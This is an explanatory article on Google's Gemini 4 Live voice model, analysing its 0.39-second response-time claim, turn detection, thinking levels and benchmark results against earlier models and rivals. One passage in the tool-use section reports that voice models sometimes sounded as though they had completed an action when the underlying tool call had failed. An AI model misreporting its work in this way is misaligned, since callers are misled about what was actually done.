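# Response time, live vision and proactive video in Google's Gemini 4 Live

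## What is Gemini 4 Live, and what was new in it?

Gemini 4 Live is Google's AI model for real-time spoken conversation. It takes in speech and pictures from a camera or screen, and answers aloud. Google released it on 2 December 2026 with a blog post by Li and Crew (2026), *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*.

Google puts Gemini 4 Live's time to first audio at 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the previous model's (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). This is the delay between the end of a request and the first sound of the reply. In Search Live, the spoken-conversation feature of Google Search, the model now adds visual responses, which are pictures or cards shown on screen alongside the spoken answer. Developers also get proactive video, a mode in which the model watches a camera or screen feed and speaks without a new prompt when something relevant changes.

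### A model, two features and an interface

Google uses the word "Live" for several things. Gemini 4 Live is a model, the trained network that turns sound and pictures into speech. Gemini Live, with no number, is the feature that lets people hold spoken conversations in the Gemini app or with Google's home devices. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gemini 4 Live as the new voice model behind live conversations in the app.

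Gemini Live existed as a feature before the Gemini 4 Live model. In December 2025 Google was moving both Gemini Live and Search Live onto Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, according to the announcement reprinted in Releasebot's *Gemini Release Notes*. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, published the model card (a short technical description) for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on 26 March 2026. Gemini 3.8 Live came out that September and Gemini 4 Live that December. A review of "Gemini Live" is therefore of little use for judging Gemini 4 Live unless it is clear when the reviewer tried it and on what product.

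The Live API is the programming interface through which developers stream sound and video to Google's live models and get speech back. Most people will use it only through other companies' products. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* suggests shopping assistants, game characters, smart glasses and agents that sort everyday banking requests. Developers specify the model when they set up each session, so the interface, too, outlasts any one model. In November the recommended name was still "gemini-3.8-live".

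The companion release, Gemini 4 Live Translate, interprets speech and does not hold a conversation. Its predecessor translated while the person was still talking, and Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* contrasts this design with turn-by-turn systems. Because a translator of that kind does not wait for a finished request, its delay is not the same measurement as Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 seconds.

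### How a spoken exchange works

Users of a typed chatbot press a key to show that they have finished. Speech has no equally clear signal, and a good part of the engineering in a voice system compensates for the lack of one.

The exchange starts with a connection that stays open for the whole session and carries sound in both directions. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes how this worked in October 2026, when Gemini 3.8 Live was the current model. Gemini 4 Live uses the same interface, so the steps below should still hold, though Google may have changed some default values. The app sends raw microphone sound in small pieces, at 16,000 samples a second. The reply also arrives in pieces, at 24,000 samples a second, and the app can start playing it before the model has finished producing it.

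Google's server runs voice activity detection software to detect speech in the incoming stream. The software always detects speech slightly after it starts, so the server keeps a short stretch of audio from before the moment of detection. Without that padding, the model could miss the first syllable.

The next step, end-of-turn detection, is harder. It determines whether the user has finished or only paused. The Live API mainly uses silence for this. If nobody speaks for a set time, the server closes the turn. The default wait is about 800 milliseconds, and Google recommends between 500 and 800.

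Suppose someone says "Book a table for Friday", thinks for 0.6 seconds, and adds "no, Saturday". With a wait of 800 milliseconds, the server treats all of this as one request. With a wait of 500 it closes the turn after "Friday", and the correction arrives as an interruption. If a developer cuts the wait to 100 or 200 milliseconds, ordinary pauses for breath break a sentence into fragments, the model gets each fragment without the rest, and Google warns that both transcription and answers get worse. A wait of two seconds or more avoids the problem, but then the user sits through two seconds of silence after every remark. (Oddly, the sample configuration in the same guide sets the wait to 100 milliseconds. A developer who copies it gets the very behaviour that Google advises against further down.)

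Developers can avoid the fixed wait. In what Google calls hybrid detection, the app runs its own detector on the user's device and signals the server when speech has ended. The server then answers at once, and its silence timer serves only as a fallback. Developers can also turn off the server's detection and have the app mark the start and end of every turn.

Neither method removes the wait, because the detector on the device also needs some silence to detect that the speaker has finished. For the fully manual arrangement, Google advises waiting at least 0.5 seconds, which saves up to about 0.3 seconds per turn compared with the server's default of 0.8. That default is about twice the 0.39-second response time Google gives for Gemini 4 Live, so it matters a great deal whether a published response time includes the wait.

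The Live API has an optional setting called proactive audio, which lets the model stay silent when the audio it picks up isn't relevant, such as a remark to someone else in the room. This is easy to confuse with proactive video, which has the model speak without being asked.

Once the turn is closed, the model replies, and the user can interrupt at any point, which engineers call barge-in. When the server detects the user's voice during a reply, it cancels the rest of the reply. It also cancels any pending function calls (requests by the model to outside software, for instance to make a booking) and sends the app a list of them. In the example above, this might prevent the unwanted Friday booking, provided that it had not already gone through.

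When the user interrupts, the app may still hold speech that has arrived but not yet played. The developer has to stop playback and clear that speech, or the voice will keep talking over the user. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, the model keeps a memory of the whole session, and after an interruption that memory retains whatever the server had already sent to the app. If the server was a sentence ahead of playback, the memory will include a sentence the user never heard.

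### One model in place of three

Voice assistants have often worked in three steps. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

Every stage adds some delay. The recogniser has to settle on a transcript, which takes time because later sounds can change how it interprets earlier ones. The language model has to read that transcript and write at least the first words of an answer. The synthesiser needs enough of those words to give them a natural intonation before it can start speaking. Engineers shorten the total delay by overlapping the stages, so that the synthesiser starts on the first phrase while the language model is writing the second. Some waiting remains at each handover, and there is more of it if the three programs run on different companies' servers.

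Models like Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 4 Live take in and produce sound directly, which Google calls "native audio". One model does the work of a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser. Agora, which sells tools for building voice agents, automatically switches off those three components when a developer turns on one of Google's live models.

That removes the handovers, but it does not shorten the end-of-turn wait, the network delay, the model's own computation, or the time outside tools take to respond. It also does not explain why Gemini 4 Live is faster than its predecessor, because Gemini 3.8 Live already worked directly on sound. So did the 2.5 model of December 2025, as its name indicates.

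Besides being faster, the direct design gives the model the speaker's tone of voice. In a chain, the language model receives only a transcript, where the word "fine" looks the same whether the speaker was pleased or furious. Google's live models receive the sound itself, and the Live API has an optional setting that adapts the reply to the user's tone. An advantage of the chain is that developers can log, check or correct the text between stages before anyone hears it. Google's native audio models respond only in audio, so a developer who wants text has to request a transcription as well.

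### Gemini 3.8 Live and its Extended Thinking version

Gemini 4 Live's predecessor was a pair of models, Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Google released both on 15 September 2026 in a post by Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026), *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Google recommended Gemini 3.8 Live as the default for most voice agents that need quick replies, and Extended Thinking for work that needs more reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page describes Gemini 3.8 Live as the economical choice for large volumes of calls, and says Extended Thinking works through difficult problems in several steps while narrating its progress.

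Both models reason, but only Extended Thinking lets the developer set how much. Plain Gemini 3.8 Live mixes reasoning into the conversation. Extended Thinking has a thinking level of low, medium or high, and it reasons in the background, so it can still be working after it finishes speaking. The usual signal that a turn is complete therefore no longer means that the session is idle, and the developer has to check a separate status to find out.

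The other big change in September was in how the models use outside tools. The older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did not begin to respond until a function call had returned its result. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* that the two 3.8 models can run such calls in the background while they keep talking. The models can also start with a short opener, such as "let me check that", before they answer. An opener makes the conversation more natural, but it also means that the first sound a user hears may contain no part of the answer.

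Comparisons between Gemini 4 Live and "Gemini 3.8 Live" need to specify whether they mean the plain model or Extended Thinking. Google's claimed threefold gain in speed is relative to the plain model, but several of the best results from September belong to Extended Thinking. Wheatley reports that Extended Thinking scored a record 82.6 on the Speech to Speech Quality Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, while plain Gemini 3.8 Live came first on EVA-Bench, a test run by the software company ServiceNow. The plain model's speed and Extended Thinking's score can't be combined into one baseline, because no single model had both.

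Developers can adjust Gemini 4 Live's thinking level to suit the task, according to McNeal. In September, they could do this only with the Extended Thinking version. McNeal's account of the new launch includes no separate Extended Thinking model.

In other respects the new model is close to the old ones. Gemini 3.8 Live could already take in live pictures, so the visual change is in what the model does with a screen or camera feed. The amount of material it can handle in a session has not grown. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a software directory entry that summarises Google DeepMind's model card, gives limits of 128,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output (a token is a small unit of text, sound or image data), the same as for the 3.8 models. Developers can now choose from more than 2,000 voices, up from the 30 prebuilt ones that Google Cloud offered in November. McNeal also counts custom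 voice replication among the additions, although Google Cloud's customers could copy a voice for use in a session before the launch.

According to TrustList, Gemini 4 Live is built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the previous generation, with some extra abilities from a newer model named Gemini 4 Hydrogen. If that is right, Gemini 4 Live may not reason as well as the text models that share its number. TrustList also gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, almost two years before release. For anything more recent, the model depends on what the user tells it or on a tool such as Google Search, and a search takes time even if the model starts speaking quickly.

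## What does the 0.39-second figure measure?

Google's 0.39-second figure is the time from when Gemini 4 Live receives a request to the first sound of its reply, according to *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩至不到 2 秒* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). The model may need much longer to finish the task. Users will usually wait longer than 0.39 seconds for that first sound, mainly because the system first has to work out that they have stopped speaking.

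The figure most likely comes from Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses the term "time to first audio" for a measurement on those questions, and Google uses the same term in its announcement. Google's evaluation notes for an earlier voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, also credit Artificial Analysis with running Big Bench Audio. 凤凰网 attributes the 0.39 seconds to Google's own tests, but the figure could still come from Big Bench Audio, since anyone can download the questions and Google may have run them itself.

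### When the clock starts and stops

Artificial Analysis defines time to first audio as the average number of seconds a model takes to generate its first audio token across the Big Bench Audio questions. An audio token is a very short slice of sound, so the measurement can end before the model has finished a word. That first sound may also be part of an introductory phrase rather than the answer.

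The firm's definition does not specify when timing starts, and other descriptions disagree. According to LLM Reference's *TTFA*, a glossary entry on the firm's measurement, timing runs from the end of the user's speech until the first byte of sound arrives. According to 凤凰网's account of Google's test, it starts when the model receives the request. For speech, these two starting points can be most of a second apart, because the server normally waits through a silence before it treats a request as complete.

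By default, the server waits 0.8 seconds after the user stops speaking before it closes the turn. If the reply begins 0.39 seconds after that, the response time is 1.19 seconds measured from the user's last syllable, or 0.39 seconds measured from when the turn closes.

Unless Google has greatly changed its turn detection for the new model, its 0.39-second figure must leave out most of this silence, because the figure is shorter than even the 0.5-second silence that Google recommends as a minimum.

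A test program can easily avoid the wait because it plays a recording with a known end point and can signal to the server immediately that the turn is over. If the recording ends with some silence, the server's timer may also run out before the test starts timing the response. When an ordinary user speaks into a phone, the end of the turn isn't known in advance.

LLM Reference also calls the result a median, while Artificial Analysis defines it as an average. The two can differ noticeably. If nine replies start after 0.30 seconds and a tenth starts after 1.20 seconds, the average is 0.39 seconds but the median is 0.30. Artificial Analysis ran the test, so its definition is more reliable. If the 0.39-second figure comes from that test, it is an average, and some replies took longer to start.

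### The questions in Big Bench Audio

Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced the questions to test whether models reason less well when they work directly with sound. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly when it read them and replied in writing, but its voice counterpart answered 66% correctly when it listened and spoke.

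The firm took the questions from Big Bench Hard, an older collection of difficult written problems. It chose four kinds that still make sense when someone reads them aloud, with 250 questions of each:

- *Formal fallacies* give some premises, for instance about who is a close friend of whom, and ask whether a conclusion follows.
- *Navigate* gives a series of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point.
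- *Object counting* gives a list of possessions and asks how many belong to some class, such as fruit.
- *Web of lies* gives a chain of people who each vouch for or accuse the one before, and asks whether the last one tells the truth.

One of the counting questions lists nine kinds of fruit, from three blackberries to a single plum, and the correct total is 14. The model can keep a running count while it listens, but the total isn't certain until the list ends. On questions like this, it can still start its reply quickly, with words such as "You have", before it has worked out the number.

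The firm made the recordings with 23 synthetic voices from highly ranked speech generators. It transcribed each recording and compared the transcript with the original text by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Staff then checked the unclear cases by hand.

Grading is separate from timing. In the 2024 version, a speech recogniser transcribed each spoken answer and a language model compared the text with the official answer. Artificial Analysis has since changed the accuracy scoring twice. In March 2026 it began to include unanswered questions in the total, where it had previously left out failed responses, and in May it improved the grading of long-winded answers. The definition of time to first audio doesn't require a correct answer, so a wrong answer can be just as fast as a right one.

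Every model gets the same recordings, so the test is a reasonable way to compare models. It is a weaker guide to how long someone will wait in a real conversation, because the synthetic speech is clean and each question is a single audio file that calls for a single spoken answer. A real session may include background noise, a long history and a camera feed, any of which could change how soon the model starts speaking.

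The firm tests some of these conditions separately. In one test, the model has to collect a detail such as a phone number or an address, once under regular conditions, once with heavy line noise and once with heavy speech effects. Another test measures how often a model stays quiet during a natural pause and how often it starts talking when the speaker has finished. Both tests produce success rates, not measurements of how quickly the model starts talking. In August 2026 the firm replaced the turn-taking test in its overall speech index with a measure of task success. A customer who compares models only by that index and by time to first audio could therefore choose one that often cuts people off.

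### How much faster is it than earlier models?

McNeal quotes Google's claim that Gemini 4 Live cuts time to first audio by "over 3x" compared with Gemini 3.8 Live. If that claim and Google's 0.39-second figure are both exact, the older model took more than 1.17 seconds, and the new one saves more than 0.78 seconds per reply. 凤凰网 also gives the old time as more than one second.

Google had a quicker model before Gemini 3.8 Live. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, from March 2026, had a time to first audio of 0.96 seconds at its minimal thinking level, according to the news site Aigazine. If the same test produced all three figures, Google's models became about 0.22 seconds slower to start between March and September, and more than a quarter of Gemini 4 Live's 0.79-second improvement over Gemini 3.8 Live only reverses that slowdown. Gemini 4 Live is still much faster than the March model at its quickest,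 starting 0.57 seconds sooner, or about 2.5 times as fast.

### Which thinking level produced the figure?

The 0.39 seconds probably applies to the lowest thinking level, MINIMAL, which is the default. AI Founders' *Gemini 4 Live stojí třetinu ceny OpenAI* (2026), a Czech commentary, links the speed gain to this level, which has the shortest delay according to Google's documentation. The other levels, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, turn on background reasoning, and Google recommends them for calls in which outside tools take several seconds.

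AI Founders also cites Rajesh Beri, who concluded from Google's list of changes that the speed figure and the model's best-known task score come from different settings. Google gives that score for a high thinking level. This evidence is second-hand, and McNeal reports the two numbers together without giving a setting for either. But Beri's conclusion fits Google's description of the thinking levels, and no source attributes the 0.39-second figure to a higher level.

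Aigazine reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 2.98 seconds to start at its highest level, 3.1 times as long as at minimal. Google claims about the same difference in start time between Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 4 Live. Raising the level to HIGH may delay speech less on Gemini 4 Live, because the extra reasoning runs in the background, but developers who raise it can't assume a 0.39-second start until they have timed it.

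If Google measured the new model at MINIMAL, it may have compared plain Gemini 3.8 Live, which had no reasoning control, with a model whose reasoning was turned down. Some of the gain could then come from the setting and some from the model, and readers can't separate the two using the published figures.

The launch coverage, including McNeal's and 凤凰网's reports of the gain, doesn't explain how Google made responses start faster. TrustList's summary of the model card doesn't either.

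### Is it faster than OpenAI's models?

*0.39秒就能开口！谷歌发布Gemini 4系列两款音频模型 响应速度超OpenAI* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), claims in its headline that Gemini 4 Live responds faster than OpenAI. The headline doesn't give a time for OpenAI or name an OpenAI model. This is a serious gap because OpenAI has several voice models, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and GPT-Live-1. A fair ranking would need each model's start time on the same questions, timed from the same point and with the level of reasoning stated.

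Even then, the models may divide the work differently. When Artificial Analysis runs GPT-Live-1 on customer-service tasks, it instructs the voice model to hand reasoning and tool use to a separate model in the background. A system like that can start talking before the background model has worked anything out, so its start time would be a poor measure of how soon the reasoning is done.

Accuracy scores don't measure response time. Aigazine reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, Grok Voice Agent 92.9% and Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime 97.0%. Those are percentages of correct answers, and a model can score high and still be slow to start responding.

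### What does the user wait for?

From the user's side, the wait runs from the last syllable of the request to the first sound from the speaker. It is roughly a sum of four parts:

Wait = E + A + N + D

E is the silence before the system treats the turn as over, and A is the model's time to first audio. N is the delay from the user's network connection, and D is the delay from the user's device.

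| Part of the wait | Time | Does the 0.39 seconds include it? |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn detection (E) | About 0.8 seconds by default | No, or only a small part |
| Time to first audio (A) | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| Added network delay (N) | Depends on the connection | No |
| Device audio (D) | Depends on the device | No |

Adding the default 0.8 seconds of silence to the 0.39 seconds gives 1.19 seconds, plus the network and device delays. If the app detects the end of speech itself and waits only 0.5 seconds, the minimum Google advises, the total falls to 0.89 seconds plus the same two delays.

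The 0.39 seconds already includes some network travel time if the test program's clock stops when the sound arrives, as LLM Reference describes, because the program also has to reach Google's servers. N, the network part, should therefore cover only what the user's connection adds to that. A weak mobile signal will increase N, and so will an app that sends the sound through its own company's servers on the way to Google.

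Device delay has several causes. The app has to record a full chunk of microphone audio before sending it, and at the Live API's sampling rate a chunk of 1,600 samples takes a tenth of a second. When the reply arrives, the app may buffer a little speech so that small gaps in the connection don't make the voice stutter. Wireless headphones add more delay.

The user's total wait falls by less than the threefold drop in start time because the other parts of the wait stay the same. With the default silence of 0.8 seconds and a start time of 1.18 seconds, a user of Gemini 3.8 Live waited 1.98 seconds, excluding network and device delays. With Gemini 4 Live, the wait is 1.19 seconds. The user saves 0.79 seconds on every reply, which is easy to notice, but the whole wait is only about 1.7 times shorter. If the network and device together add 0.2 seconds to both waits, the ratio drops to about 1.6.

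The silence is now the largest known part of the wait. Its share has risen from about 40% of the 1.98 seconds to about 67% of the 1.19. At the default setting, the user would wait 0.8 seconds even if the model started instantly, so further large savings will have to come mostly from better end-of-turn detection.

LLM Reference gives 0.2 seconds as the natural gap between human speakers and describes delays under 0.3 seconds as generally imperceptible. The 0.39-second figure is not directly comparable with the human gap, which runs from the end of one person's speech to the start of the other's. That gap includes the time the listener takes to realise that it is their turn, which the 0.39 seconds leaves out. The matching figure for Gemini 4 Live at the default setting is at least 1.19 seconds, about six times the human gap.

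This arithmetic does not apply to proactive video, where the model speaks without a spoken request, so there is no last syllable to time from. For ordinary conversation, anyone can measure the full wait in a particular app by recording both voices on a second device and timing the gap between them. A useful average takes a few dozen exchanges, including some in which the speaker pauses mid-sentence.

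## How soon does the answer itself arrive, and how good is it?

Gemini 4 Live's answer usually arrives later than 0.39 seconds, because the model tends to say something else first. In Artificial Analysis's test, 95% of the model's answers began with an opener such as "Let me...". On an easy question, saying two such words can take up all the time the faster start saves. The new model does much better than Google's September models on hard tasks, but in blind test calls people have preferred plain Gemini 3.8 Live.

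### How much time does an opener use up?

The delay before the answer itself is roughly:

Time to answer = time to first audio + (words in the opener ÷ speaking rate)

Suppose Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds and says 2.5 words a second. A two-word opener takes 0.8 seconds, so an answer that follows it directly starts after 0.39 + 0.8 = 1.19 seconds. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists a start time of 1.18 seconds for plain Gemini 3.8 Live. If the older model went straight to the answer, its users heard the answer just as soon. With a four-word opener such as "let me check that", the new model would reach the answer after 1.99 seconds, 0.81 seconds later than the older model.

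The older model may not have gone straight to the answer, though, because it could use openers too. Wheatley's report doesn't give how often it did, and the size of the real gain depends on that. Suppose all openers are two words long and a share *p* of the older model's replies had one. Then the average time saved on the answer itself is:

Time saved = 0.79 − 0.8 × (0.95 − *p*)

If the older model never used openers, the saving is 0.03 seconds, too little to notice. If it used them half the time, the saving is 0.43 seconds. The saving reaches the full 0.79 seconds only if the older model used them as often as the new one does.

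### Why speak before the answer is ready?

The arithmetic so far applies when the model could have answered at once. Often it can't, and then an opener may not delay the answer. The user hears the answer when the opener ends or when the answer is ready, whichever is later. If the model needs three seconds to look up a train time, a two-word opener, which ends after 1.19 seconds, fills part of the silence without delaying the answer. If someone asks for seven times eight and the answer is ready after half a second, the same opener delays it by about 0.7 seconds.

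An opener also holds the system's turn in the conversation. A caller who hears nothing for three seconds may wonder whether the system heard the request and repeat it, which may interrupt the reply the model was preparing.

People expect each other to reply after a very short gap. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of everyday conversation in ten languages. The average gap was about 0.21 seconds. Japanese speakers were the quickest, averaging under 0.01 seconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 0.47. Replies that didn't answer the question, such as "I don't know", tended to come later than answers, so listeners have some reason to hear a long silence as a sign of trouble.

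Gemini 4 Live is still slow by that standard. Its full wait at the default setting is at least 1.19 seconds, about two and a half times the Danish average. After a two-word opener, the answer comes at 1.99 seconds.

People may be more patient with machines. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych and colleagues (2025) had people talk with AI characters in virtual reality, varying the response delay and using fillers, such as gestures and short phrases, during the wait. Delays above four seconds made the experience worse. Natural fillers made the responses seem faster, especially when the delay was long.

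That result supports using an opener before a slow search or difficult reasoning. It gives much less support for using one before a reply that would have been ready in half a second anyway, and a model that uses an opener 95% of the time is probably doing so in both situations. The share may be lower in casual conversation, where fewer questions need working out. The result also comes from virtual reality, an unusual setting in which a character can fill a pause with gestures, which a voice on the phone can't do.

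*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says a delay of under half a second suits real-time interaction, which is a stricter target than four seconds. Gemini 4 Live meets that target if the delay is measured to the first sound, but not if it is measured to the first word of an answer that follows a two-word opener.

### What do the thinking levels change?

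Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the thinking levels of Gemini 3 models as relative allowances rather than fixed amounts of reasoning. A higher level lets the model reason for longer, and even the minimal level doesn't guarantee that reasoning is off.

The level can greatly affect the quality of the answer. On the spoken puzzles of Big Bench Audio, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gets 71.3% right at minimal and 96.6% at high, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 goes from 71.8% to 96.6%.

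Until recently, users had to wait longer for those better answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took about three seconds to start speaking at its high level. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives GPT-Realtime-2's response time as 1.12 seconds at minimal effort and 2.33 at high. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the same 2.33 seconds in June, when it launched its overall index of speech models, but its current leaderboard lists 1.14 seconds for high effort.

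Gemini 4 Live appears to avoid this trade-off. The leaderboard lists it only as "Gemini 4 Live (High)", with 98.3% on Big Bench Audio and a start time of 0.39 seconds, so the 0.39-second figure comes from the high thinking level. Rajesh Beri was therefore wrong to conclude that Google's speed and task scores came from different settings. The inference from Google's documentation that the speed figure came from the minimal level was also wrong.

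The time the model takes to start responding has fallen from 3 seconds to 0.39 at the same nominal level. The most likely reason is that the model now starts speaking before it finishes reasoning, and the opener covers some of the time it needs. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking also reasoned in the background and took 1.35 seconds to start at its high level.

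On a subset of Big Bench Audio, Artificial Analysis spent $4.15 per hour of input audio on Gemini 4 Live with high thinking, compared with $0.84 on plain Gemini 3.8 Live. TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reports that Google charges the same rates for both models. If so, the new model must be using far more tokens, probably mostly for reasoning.

A developer who leaves Gemini 4 Live at its default, the minimal level, may not get the 98.3% score. The leaderboard has no result for that level, and the 25-point drop in Gemini 3.1 Flash Live suggests the score could be lower. McNeal's launch report doesn't give the level Google chose for its own apps.

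### How does it keep talking while tools run?

To move a restaurant booking, a voice agent has to find the old booking, check for free tables and make the change, and each step is a function call that takes time.

According to TestingCatalog, Gemini 4 Live acknowledges the request right away and keeps talking while it works. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026) links the adjustable thinking levels to this immediate response. The 3.8 models already worked this way.

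Suppose the three steps of the restaurant request take four seconds in total. A model that waits for them leaves the caller in silence for at least four seconds, about the delay that began to bother the people in virtual reality. A model that talks while it works can acknowledge the request after 0.39 seconds and perhaps ask whether the party is still four people. The confirmation comes no sooner, but the caller knows something is happening, and the model may have collected a detail it needs.

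An acknowledgement such as "I'll move that to Saturday" can sound as though the job is already done. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) notes that in some conversations the model sounded as though it had completed the action when the necessary tool call had failed. That observation is from August and so concerns earlier models, but a model that talks before it has its results has more chances to give this impression. A developer can reduce the risk by having the app show a confirmation only after the tool call succeeds.

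### How well does it complete customer-service calls?

Google's main evidence that Gemini 4 Live does useful work is its score on τ-Voice 2.0. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, designed the test, and Artificial Analysis runs it. The model plays the agent on a simulated call and must complete a task.

The test has 150 tasks in English, 50 each for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Artificial Analysis uses another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as the caller, and a speech generator reads its lines aloud in one of two designed voices. Calls can last up to 40 minutes.

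In a typical airline task, a caller asks to change a flight, and the agent has to do so within the airline's policy. It must identify the booking, look up what the fare allows, find a flight that fits, agree on it with the caller and enter the change. The program then compares the airline's database with the correct final state. The agent fails if it describes the new flight perfectly but never enters the change, or if it enters a change that the policy forbids. Some tasks also check the agent's actions or what it told the caller.

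The score is the share of tasks that the model passes on the first attempt, averaged over the three industries and then over three trials. The firm reruns calls that break down for technical reasons and calls in which the simulated caller contradicts its instructions.

Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% at the high thinking level, against 65.1% for its predecessor. On average, it passed about 119 of the 150 tasks, up from about 98. The gain is 14.5 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms, though McNeal calls it "about a 14% improvement".

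That difference is too large to put down to luck. If the three trials of 150 tasks were 450 independent attempts, a score near 80% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.7 points. Repeated attempts at the same task are not really independent, so the true margin is wider, but the gain would be well outside the margin even with only 150 attempts.

#### Which predecessor scored 65.1%?

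TestingCatalog attributes the 65.1% to "Gemini 3.8 Live", but it belongs to Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at its high level. The leaderboard's own numbers confirm this. Artificial Analysis computes its overall index as the plain average of four results: Big Bench Audio (B), τ-Voice (T), task success in live calls (S) and a preference score (A) that it derives from a model's rating in those calls. Given the index (I) and the other three results, anyone can work out the τ-Voice score:

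T = 4 × I − B − S − A

For Extended Thinking, this gives 4 × 79.1 − 97.7 − 86.0 − 67.5 = 65.2, which matches 65.1 within rounding. For plain Gemini 3.8 Live it gives 4 × 76.0 − 91.7 − 94.6 − 82.0 = 35.7. (The index uses a frozen copy of each rating, so these results are approximate.)

Google's launch claims compare Gemini 4 Live with plain Gemini 3.8 Live for speed and with Extended Thinking for task success. This understates the new model's lead, because each claim uses the comparison with the smaller gap. Gemini 4 Live starts about 3.5 times as fast as Extended Thinking and scores 14.5 points higher. It starts three times as fast as the plain model and scores about 44 points higher.

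The leaderboard's summary table lists 75.0% for Gemini 4 Live, not 79.6%. The 75.0% is probably from τ-Voice 1.0, an older version whose scores are not comparable. The same column lists 68.6% for Extended Thinking, the τ-Voice score Wheatley reported in September.

The simulated calls are easier than everyday requests in some ways, because the caller follows instructions, has a clear voice and presumably never hangs up in annoyance. But they are also harder, because the agent has to follow a policy through many steps, which most people never ask of a phone assistant. In an even harder test, the agent has to search 698 documents to settle banking requests, and Extended Thinking scored only 35.1%.

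### Do rival models do better?

Phonic 1.1, from the voice company Phonic, scores 87.1% on τ-Voice 2.0, 7.5 points higher than Gemini 4 Live. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scores 80.4% when it works with the company's Astra model in the background.

| Model and setting | τ-Voice 2.0 | Big Bench Audio | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 87.1% | 99.5% | 0.80 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 80.4% | 90.1% | 1.34 s |
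| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 79.6% | 98.3% | 0.39 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 65.1% | 97.7% | 1.35 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | About 36% (calculated) | 91.7% | 1.18 s |

The 0.8-point gap between GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 4 Live is much smaller than the margin of error, so by itself it doesn't show that either model is better. The test conditions also differed slightly, because GPT-Live-1 had extra instructions to hand work to the background model and its simulated caller ran in a different mode. Phonic's lead is more likely to be real, though with only 150 tasks it isn't certain.

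Gemini 4 Live starts responding in about half the time Phonic 1.1 takes. It also starts sooner than the quickest OpenAI entries on the leaderboard, which take 0.81 seconds. This supports the claim in 新浪网's headline that it responds faster than OpenAI, at least for the first sound.

Two other models show that a fast start is a poor guide to how well a model performs. Raon SpeechChat begins after 0.04 seconds and gets 57.5% of the Big Bench Audio questions right. Deepslate Opal begins after 0.44 seconds, almost as soon as Gemini 4 Live, but scores 17.5% on customer-service tasks, probably on the older version of the test.

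### Can one setting deliver both 0.39 seconds and 79.6%?

The speed and quality figures both come from the high thinking level, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a fast mode and a capable one.

They come from different tests, though. Artificial Analysis timed the start of speech on single recorded puzzles, where the model has no tools to call. The 79.6% comes from long calls with many tool calls, and it doesn't measure speed. A model could pause for ten seconds before every reply and still pass if it finished within 40 minutes. Gemini 4 Live probably does start quickly in such calls, because it acknowledges requests before the tools return, but we can't confirm that from the published score.

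The two figures also don't give the time to a correct answer, because the first sound nearly always belongs to an opener. A tester could easily make a better measurement from the Big Bench Audio recordings by transcribing each reply with time stamps, marking the first word of the answer and reporting the delay up to that word. For a question with a one-word answer, such as whether an argument is valid, the tester could also time the word that gives the answer.

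### Which model do people prefer to talk to?

Artificial Analysis also runs the Speech Agent Arena, where paid, screened participants talk to the models. Each participant gets a scenario and calls two models, one after the other, without knowing which they are, then must choose the one they preferred overall.

In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the model has to use tools, for instance to order two different pizzas and a side dish for less than $45 including delivery. In the other 20, it only has to give information, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours. The firm turns the choices into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is 100 points higher than another's, people should prefer it in about 64% of comparisons.

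In early December, Gemini 4 Live ranked only 19th on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, with a rating of 949 to Extended Thinking's 927. Ratings on the September version typically had a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 30 points either way. If the intervals are still that size, the two models' ranges overlap, so the arena doesn't establish that people prefer the new one.

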